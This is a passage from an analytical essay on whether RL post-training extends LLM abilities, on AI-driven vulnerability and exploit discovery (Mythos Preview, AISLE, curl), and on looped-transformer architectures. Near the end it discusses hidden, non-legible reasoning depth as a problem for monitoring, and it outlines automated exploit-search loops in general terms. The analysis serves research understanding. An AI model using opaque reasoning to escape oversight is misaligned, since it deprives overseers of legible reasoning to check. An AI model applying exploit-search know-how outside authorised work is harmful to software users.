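The trained models won at small k. Somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up, and then usually passed them. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it along the way:

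| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the last 300 steps added about 3 points for a single attempt and cost more than 4 points at 256.

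The two models solved mostly the same problems. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a listed range of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues report that base models consistently overtake trained ones as the number of attempts grows, but some of their figures look more like a tie. In their comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, where the base model already scored 96.2 per cent. On the harder set in the same comparison, three of the six were level or slightly ahead. The evidence that training does little to extend the range of problems a model can solve is therefore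 stronger than the evidence that training narrows that range.

They also claim that the trained models' solutions already exist in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, which applies the chain rule to a finished reply and averages how surprising each token is. A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of two thirds. On two AIME problems, the trained model's replies had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical replies. This is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems, both because it covers only two problems and because an average can hide a single unlikely token. If the decisive idea in a 1,000-token solution starts with a token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1 per cent, even though sampling from the base model would almost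 never produce the idea.

Other work has found much the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* reports a three-dollar check on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which training added 2.1 points with one attempt but the base model scored higher with 64. It calls the answer "decisive", which is a strong claim to base on one checkpoint and one mathematics dataset. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. The same study found that longer training also added a modest but real gain in reasoning.

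In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) found that part of the improvement from RL came from models answering before they ran out of tokens. Where base models often ran out, this accounted for most of the improvement, and a larger token budget closed most of the gap without training. Problems that only the trained model solved were rare, even though Yang gave each model only eight tries, which could miss problems the base model solves occasionally.

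Zhou offers an explanation for the losses. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and narrows what the model writes, so the rare solution can disappear before training rewards it. Zhou reduced the losses by keeping the model close to its base version on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. The narrowing therefore seems to come partly from how developers train, and developers who care about rare successes can reduce it.

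In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts (k). Distillation is ordinary next-token prediction on another model's text, so anyone who uses these results to dismiss next-token prediction has to explain why it did better here than reinforcement learning.

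### Runs that did find something new

The main reply is that these training runs were too short or too plain. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported progress on puzzles that its base model handled poorly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They created a new programming language and new families of puzzles for it, so no model could have seen them in pretraining.

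On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures would have been very unlikely if its average success rate had been even 1 in 2,000. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve it. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which improved the model enough that it occasionally produced complete solutions. After they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps. It then improved quickly and ended up solving the whole family.

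This result is hard to describe as a modest change in the odds. It also depended on the partial credit, which gave the training program information about failed attempts that would be lost with a pass-or-fail check. Exploit development could offer similar partial credit, because programs can check the intermediate stages, as ExploitBench does with its tiers. In another part of the study, trained models handled harder and recombined variants of a bouncing-ball task but did badly when the task required an unconventional solution.

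*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a comparable result for problems whose ordinary solutions don't fit into 256 tokens. The pretrained model almost never produced complete solutions to the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably produced them within 16. A model can stay under such a limit by using a valid shortcut or an invalid step that happens to give the right result, and a reward based only on results is the same for both.

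In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a model barely solved or failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The new material came from the teacher, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues for separating such contributions from search, interaction or outside information from those of the reinforcement learning they accompany.

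Other controlled experiments support the sceptics' view. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to solve problems forwards, backwards or in both directions. Reinforcement learning then helped the model taught both directions pick the right one for each problem, but models taught only one never found the other and soon stopped improving. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

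*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reconciles many of these results by whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the individual steps. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it can carry out the steps but never combines them, reinforcement learning needs help first, such as worked examples of combining them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold in a small artificial world. When too few groups of attempts contained the new behaviour and a success, training strengthened old habits. Above the threshold, the model learned the behaviour and extended it to other rules. On this account, the same procedure produces "sharpening" or "discovery" depending on where the model starts. That seems right to me for small models, but nobody outside the companies can say where a frontier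 model starts.

### Right answers by luck

A base model that gets an answer right once in 1,000 attempts may have guessed it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one at least once. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the school-level set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

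Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the check systematic in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. With ordinary pass@k, their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as before. With the stricter measure, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was less apparent on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

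The stricter measure has its own weakness, because another language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had that model check each solution several times and verified some of its hardest judgments by hand. They also required complete reasoning, so a solution that skipped steps could fail even if its idea was sound. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how fully the trained model writes out its steps.

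Lucky guesses are a less likely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up there too. But Wen and colleagues point to another team's model that kept its lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench, so the programming results also conflict. Luck is even less likely to explain successful exploits, at least where a program checks that the exploit works under changed conditions.

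### What a user can afford

Even a genuine solution may be too rare to matter. Yue and colleagues concede that drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution to any problem if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That answers the objection for the problems they tested, but not necessarily for harder ones.

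At a success rate of one in a million, a user needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is about 7 billion tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens, the largest in the AI Security Institute's network test, would allow 10,000 attempts and give a 1 per cent chance of success. If training raised the rate to one in ten, the user would go from having no exploit to having one after a few attempts, though the sceptic could still call it the same ability with better odds.

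The same arithmetic limits training. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that when a base model does poorly even with many attempts (large k), the resources needed to discover new solutions by reinforcement learning can grow exponentially. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for hard problems that a pretrained model almost never solves and for which nobody supplies hints, partial credit or examples.

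### Agents and security tasks

Most of these experiments let a model write one reply and then checked it. Results for agents, which can change their plans after learning something from a tool, look less favourable to the sceptics. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use allowed. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the reverse of the usual result in mathematics. *KARL* (2026), a project on training agents for knowledge tasks, also found improvement at every number of attempts, including on prompts that the model had previously failed to solve within a limited number of tries.

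Exploit development is more like this work with tools than like a mathematics competition, so the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested no security tasks, may not apply directly to it. The closest experiment is *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), which trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on capture-the-flag puzzles, where the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. In two of three training set-ups, pass@8 rose by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Base models in the mathematics tests often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones, so this large gain at eight attempts doesn't show whether the base Llama model would have caught up given more. Breaking weak cryptography in a puzzle is also a different task from taking control of a browser.

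Security agents can also learn without reinforcement learning. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) collected 486 successful runs by two other models on 274 challenges and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce them, token by token. Testing the sceptical view on Mythos Preview would mean comparing the finished model with its own base version, giving both the same tools and several hundred attempts at the same flaws. Anthropic's Firefox figures instead compare it with Opus 4.6, a different, older model. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, which shows only that its chance of writing such an exploit was already above zero.

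## The case that tools, harness and spending explain the gains

Giving both models the same tools would matter because the tools may account for much of the improvement. A model by itself cannot run a program, detect a crash or restart the test a thousand times. On this view, the system that exploits software consists of a model, a harness, a budget and the expertise of the people who designed the search, and a better model is only one way to improve it.

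The security firm AISLE, which builds such systems, argued this within two days of the Mythos announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat is the system, not the model," meaning that the system would be harder for competitors to copy. He divides the work into scanning a codebase for functions to examine, finding the flaw, ruling out false alarms, writing a fix and, for an attacker, building the exploit. The best model for one task may be mediocre at another. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security companies have started to build harnesses that use a mix of models.

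If the work divides up like this, running adequate models more widely can partly make up for not having a better one. Fort would rather have a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. By his count, AISLE's system has found more than 180 vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in a single release. Anthropic's models were among those it used, but didn't consistently outperform the others. These are a vendor's figures, though outsiders validated the vulnerabilities. They show that a system could find many vulnerabilities without Mythos.

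### How feedback turns guessing into search

In security work, the agent loop described earlier typically runs like this.

1. The harness starts a fresh, isolated copy of the program, so every test begins from the same state and a failure does no damage.
2. The model writes an input to test its latest guess about a flaw, and the harness runs the program on it.
3. A monitoring tool stops the program when it uses memory it shouldn't, and reports where this happened.
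4. The harness adds the report to the model's text. The model then refines the guess or drops it.
5. The loop ends when an automatic check confirms success or the budget runs out.

According to Fort, Anthropic's set-up for Mythos Preview also ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, so the model starts with the promising ones.

Feedback after each step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose success depends on ten choices with four options each, which makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Someone who learns only whether the whole combination works needs about 500,000 attempts on average. An equally skilled person who learns after each choice whether it was right needs an average of 2.5 attempts per choice, or 25 in total, and never more than 40. Independent attempts, which pass@k counts, lack this advantage because each one starts without the results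 of the others.

Feedback from real programs is much less helpful. A crash may come long after the mistake that caused it, and the output may run to hundreds of lines. The model has to work out what the result means and which guess to change, so a better model also gains more from the loop.

Few fields offer feedback as quickly and cheaply as software exploitation. Software often runs in seconds, and a thousand copies can run at once, whereas a drug trial can take years and a lawyer who loses a case can't rerun it with a different argument. Success is also unusually easy to recognise. The benchmark ExploitGym, as Epoch AI describes it, hides a secret string that a model can obtain only by running code of its own choosing, though another language model still has to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

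### Small models and isolated code

Fort tested small or cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased, to find out how much of the work needs a frontier model. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. Fort showed eight models only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function was for, and told them which data an attacker could control. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

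A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder because it depends on how arithmetic behaves at extreme values. Only one model recovered the whole chain of errors. A reader pointed out that a small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, and Fort then also tested the flawed and repaired versions three times each.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
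|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

In a forum discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort largely concedes this, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. He says his prompts often included hints, such as the kind of arithmetic behaviour to consider, but replies that a good harness would narrow the search to similar pieces of code by itself.

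A harness can cut a codebase into functions and ask a model about each one, but these models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. At that rate, in a codebase with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten would also flag about 6,660 safe ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a repaired function looks very much like a flawed one, but even a much lower rate would leave a lot to check.

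Fort sees the false alarms as a reason to invest in the system around the model. But the most convincing way to identify a false alarm is to try to trigger the flaw, and Fort didn't ask the models to do that in his test. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reports relatively few false positives partly because it is so good at producing exploits, which it can use to check its findings. If so, skill at the later stages also improves the search, and the two are harder to separate than Fort's list of tasks implies.

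The test provides little evidence about reasoning traces, because DeepSeek-R1 and the two GPT-OSS models are themselves reasoning models. Their success shows that a model can recognise some of these flaws without being large or expensive, but not that it could do so without a trace.

Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They assessed the danger well, but when he described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none proposed the same solution. Several suggested other solutions, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that Mythos may have a real advantage here, although he expects tools to narrow it. A second replication, covered by The Decoder, also left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits.

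Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was less careful. On April 9 he replied to a post from AISLE, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to NewsX. If AISLE's test was his evidence, it supports only the much narrower claim that cheaper models can recognise several of the same flaws once someone has isolated the code.

Results from complete searches are better evidence. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in one release cycle, after FreeBSD had fixed the showcased flaws. The numbers are tiny and come from an interested party, but AISLE had to find the code itself.

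### One scan of curl

curl is a program and library for transferring data, with billions of installations in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after some delay someone else ran the scan for him. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, describing behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.

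Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools he had used before. Those tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year, so the easiest flaws were gone. He added that curl was only one codebase, and that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

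Many flaws remained in curl after the scan, although Epoch AI may be right to infer that, for this one scan, earlier models had apparently found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Within weeks, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities halfway through a release cycle, a record for the project. The finished release fixed 18. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, AISLE had reported six of them, and one flaw dated from March 2001. While the count was still rising, Stenberg said that AI tools other than Mythos had found the new flaws and that the focus on Mythos was a distraction, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*.

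This is good evidence that the whole search matters. Many people with different tools found flaws that a single scan had missed, and they found the first dozen too soon for a new generation of models to be a likely explanation. The scan was also a poor test of Mythos at its best. According to the scan's report, it rechecked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code, which is a weaker check than running the program, as the loop above does.

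Reports kept arriving into the autumn. curl's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* that one could let an attacker run code remotely, though only after a long series of bad luck. The Russian article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) reports that Stenberg credited Anthropic's new free scanner for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. The article doesn't identify the flaw. If the report is accurate, it qualifies his verdict from May, though it concerns a later system.

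His next experience with the scanner was less impressive. In November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with inputs that reproduced them. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which explains part of why so few were confirmed.

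These reports show a limit of automatic checking. Running a program can establish how it behaves, but whether that behavior breaks a security rule depends on what the developers promised and how people use the software. A working exploit often establishes both the behavior and the violation. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, whereas AI reports had been "appalling" only 18 months earlier. He said an engineer can verify a report right away when it comes with a real exploit.

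### What the money bought

Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). At the later list price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the credits would pay for reading 4 trillion tokens or writing 800 billion. At roughly ten tokens per line, 4 trillion tokens is enough to read all of curl about two million times.

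Disclosed vulnerabilities then rose steeply. Epoch AI examined 21 notable organisations and found that their high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. If discoveries grew in proportion to the amount of searching, an unchanged model could have reached the May figure with about 3.6 times as much searching. It would probably take more, because searchers find the easy flaws first.

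Epoch AI therefore doesn't treat the rise as proof of a better model. Access to Mythos and the money to use it came at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The partners' accounts are mixed. Amazon's cloud division reported that Mythos Preview was better than previous models and helped it improve some of its best-tested code, which is hard to explain by money alone. Mozilla rated the model on par with elite researchers but saw no new classes of vulnerability.

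Later totals don't help separate the two explanations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, in which Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings by early November and 217 of them had been publicly fixed. The number of findings can grow as fast as Anthropic pays for scans, while the number of fixes also depends on how quickly people can check reports and write repairs. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

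The small number of fixes also doesn't show that the findings were bad. According to Help Net Security, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of the OSS Scanner and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Stenberg's much lower rate of valid findings came from a set of 45, all but one of which the scanner had rated low, in a project that other AI tools had already searched for more than a year.

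### Where the explanation falls short

The case is strong for *finding* flaws. Cheaper models can recognise at least some of the same flaws, a system built on several models has a long record of discoveries, and nobody has published results from an older model given Glasswing's budget.

The case is weaker for building exploits. Opus 4.6 also had several hundred attempts in Anthropic's Firefox tests, so more attempts can't explain Mythos Preview's far greater success. Longer attempts might explain some of it. Epoch AI is cautious about finding flaws, but it calls Mythos Preview a large improvement in exploit development.

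Critics have sometimes used evidence about one stage of exploitation to judge another. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, judges how much better Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities by a benchmark on which it scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. He calls this "solid incremental progress". But in that benchmark, CyberGym, the model is given a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that causes a crash. It doesn't test whether the model can find a flaw or build a full exploit. The lead can also look larger or smaller depending on the figures used. Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 (16.9 per cent against 33.4), but Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, which would shrink the lead to about 9 points.

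A harness also can't explain a difference between two models that both use it. ExploitBench runs its models in the same harness, so the large differences between their scores must come mainly from the models. However, a harness may suit one model better than another, particularly if its designers tuned it on that model.

Saying how much of the gain belongs to the tools and how much to the model may not even be possible. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at an exploit, two models succeed this often:

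| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0 | 2 |
| Newer model | 1 | 60 |

Giving the newer model tools adds 59 successes, and replacing the older model with the newer one when both have tools adds 58. Making both changes adds only 60, so each appears to account for nearly all of the gain, because neither adds much without the other. But if the older model already had tools, the gain between models is 58, and tools explain it only to the extent that they also improved.

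## What is public about the architecture of the newest models

A large gap between two models in the same harness could come from better training or a new architecture. Architecture matters particularly for the popular claim, because a model that no longer produced text one token at a time would need a different design. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most details of their newest designs secret, and some public claims about them are much more reliable than others.

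| | Stated by the developer | Reported by the press from unnamed sources | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Exploit ability followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy | – | About 10 trillion parameters; looped layers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4" | Use of recurrent depth | Two to four passes through the same layers |

### What Anthropic says about Mythos Preview

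Anthropic's statement about code, reasoning and autonomy describes abilities but not the mechanisms behind them. It doesn't include the number of layers or parameters, or whether the architecture differs from that of Opus 4.6. The statement is equally consistent with a larger model, longer training, better traces or more computation in each forward pass. Cheng and colleagues also describe results without explaining their cause. They call Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". They were most concerned that it could both turn flaws into primitives and combine those into complete attacks.

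Anthropic said it didn't explicitly train the model on security-related tasks, but retellings have made this claim stronger. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, omits "explicitly" and states that Anthropic didn't train the model on such tasks. The model may still have picked up security skills from general programming.

Estimates of Mythos's size are guesses, too uncertain to explain anything about its ability to exploit software. McGuinness, in *A Preview of Claude Mythos*, gives 10 trillion parameters, against an estimated 2 trillion for Opus, and infers from the economics that Mythos must be a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a small router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so most of the parameters are inactive at any moment. He also repeats estimates that about 800 million parameters are active. That would be less than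 a quarter of the number active in the smallest model in Fort's FreeBSD test, so it may be a slip for 800 billion.

*Reasoning Depth, Not Model Scale* proposed that Mythos loops its layers, but this is also speculation. Strong performance on long problems can't confirm it, since a larger or better-trained model would also do well on them. An independent test cited in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* is weak evidence against it. In that test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a written trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Heavy looping should help with this kind of task, so a heavily looped Anthropic model would probably have come closer to Astra. But Fable 5.1 is a later model than Mythos Preview and may have a different design.

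### How a looped transformer works

Some openly released models do loop, and anyone can inspect them. A transformer's layers, also called blocks, each have their own weights. An ordinary transformer passes each token's internal state, often a list of thousands of numbers, through each block once. A looped transformer sends the state through some or all of the same blocks again before it produces the next token. This is called recurrent depth, and the basic idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

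Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026 that Raschka describes in detail, has 22 blocks and runs the whole stack twice. If S stands for the stack and x for the input, the two designs compute

ordinary model: next-token probabilities = output(S(x))

looped model: next-token probabilities = output(S(S(x)))

The 23rd step reuses the weights of block 1, the 24th reuses those of block 2, and so on, for 44 block applications in total.

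| | 22 blocks, run once | 22 blocks, run twice | 44 different blocks, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Parameters to store | 3 billion | 3 billion | about 5.25 billion |
| Computation in the blocks | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| Cache for earlier tokens | 1× | 2× | 2× |

The 5.25 billion figure is less than twice 3 billion because about a quarter of Nanbeige's parameters are in the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, and a deeper model wouldn't need more of those parameters.

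Looping thus saves memory for weights but not arithmetic, compared with an equally deep model. It also doesn't shrink the cache of intermediate results that the model keeps for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The state differs on the second pass, so the model has to store a second set of results. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

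They chose two passes because additional passes brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary model that had already been trained. If this holds for larger models, a company that wants the full benefit of looping has to decide to use it before its most expensive training run.

Other designs loop more, or vary the number of passes. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 block applications. A learned gate can take the answer from an earlier pass, but the released code still computes all four. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small router sets the number of passes for each token. An ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, but the looped design caught up at larger sizes and often did better. Small experiments therefore may not predict what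 looping would do at the scale of Astra.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trained model can gain from extra loops. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two initial blocks, four shared blocks that loop, and two final blocks. Each loop also receives the output of the initial blocks, so the original input remains available. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, which lets a user choose the number later. Eight loops make 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 block applications, 32 loops make 132, and 64 make 260.

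According to Raschka, the benefit of looping depended on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, performance largely levelled off after about eight loops. School mathematics problems and short programming tasks benefited from more. In another 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Exploit development needs both knowledge and reasoning, since a developer has to know how software is built and work out what it will do. Looping would help mainly with the reasoning.

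None of this shows that looping is better than spending the same resources on an ordinary model. *SMELT*, a study from September 2026, compared the two using mixture-of-experts models of up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens. The researchers ran the middle half of the blocks twice and narrowed the network to keep computation per token about the same. They added experts to restore the parameter count and adjusted the attention layers to keep the cache comparable. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text as accurately as the ordinary models.

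An ordinary model would need about 7 to 22 per cent more training computation to match them. That advantage is useful when a training run is very expensive, but it is small compared with the gap between two and 181 working Firefox exploits. A modest gain in predicting text could in principle bring a larger gain on difficult tasks, but SMELT didn't test exploits.

### The reports about Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that OpenAI used recurrent depth for a portion of the model's architecture. He describes it as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. For a given stack of blocks, however, looping uses more computing power, as Nanbeige shows. It could save computing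 power only compared with a model of similar ability that uses more, or if the looped model writes fewer tokens.

Looping adds sequential steps to Astra's computation, because the second pass needs the result of the first. TechCrunch was therefore misleading when it wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), that the technique lets Astra work "outside of the sequential thinking" of most reasoning models. The extra steps don't produce text that a person could read, which is why the report alarmed safety researchers.

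Astra probably loops to some extent. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several other OpenAI researchers criticised The Information, saying OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That is close to a confirmation, but Kahn is paraphrasing, and the post by Pachocki that Raschka quotes doesn't mention looping. Raschka considered looping highly likely but unconfirmed in September, while Understanding AI presented it as fact in October.

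They say much less about how important the looping is. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data probably explain most of Astra's success, and that The Information overestimated the contribution of looping. This is an informed outsider's opinion, but the exploit scores give it some support. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports ExploitBench scores of 100 per cent for Astra and 78.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI writes that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra. If so, most of the ability that ExploitBench measures predates looping. The remaining 21.5 points could come from looping, training or both, since OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment and gives no separate result for the architecture.

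### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

Pachocki's post contains the most specific statement OpenAI has made about Astra's design. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's present frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows every operation a network performs and which results each operation uses. Its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each depends on the result of the one before.

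Running the same block twice adds as much depth as running two different blocks. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer network whose middle two layers run three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a depth of eight. A diagram that showed only depth would look the same for this network as for an ordinary one with eight different layers.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for the sake of argument, in which case a factor of two allows anything from 60 to 240. Very different designs would fit:

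| Hypothetical design | Depth in layers | Within a factor of two of 120? |
|---|---|---|
| 180 different layers, run once | 180 | Yes |
| 240 different layers, run once | 240 | Yes |
| 120 layers, all run twice | 240 | Yes |
| 100 layers, with the middle 50 run three times | 200 | Yes |
| 120 layers, all run ten times | 1,200 | No |

Pachocki's statement therefore implies a limit on how much Astra can loop, but it doesn't settle whether Astra loops at all. His phrase "confused reporting" doesn't settle it either, since he could have been referring to the claim about looping or to the conclusions people drew from it. Astral Codex Ten supposes that OpenAI chose two to four passes, which is a reasonable guess, but Pachocki gave no number.

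"Layer" is also a loose unit, because one design may do more work inside a layer than another. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal from an AI safety organisation, counts elementary operations instead. For a standard transformer, it gives the approximate depth as

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The width is how many numbers a token's internal state contains, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 16,384 and a text of 1,048,576 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 operations. A network with 120 layers, or one with 60 layers that runs twice, then has a depth of 11,160. Among open reasoning models that write their working as text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. It doesn't know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any had more than double that depth.

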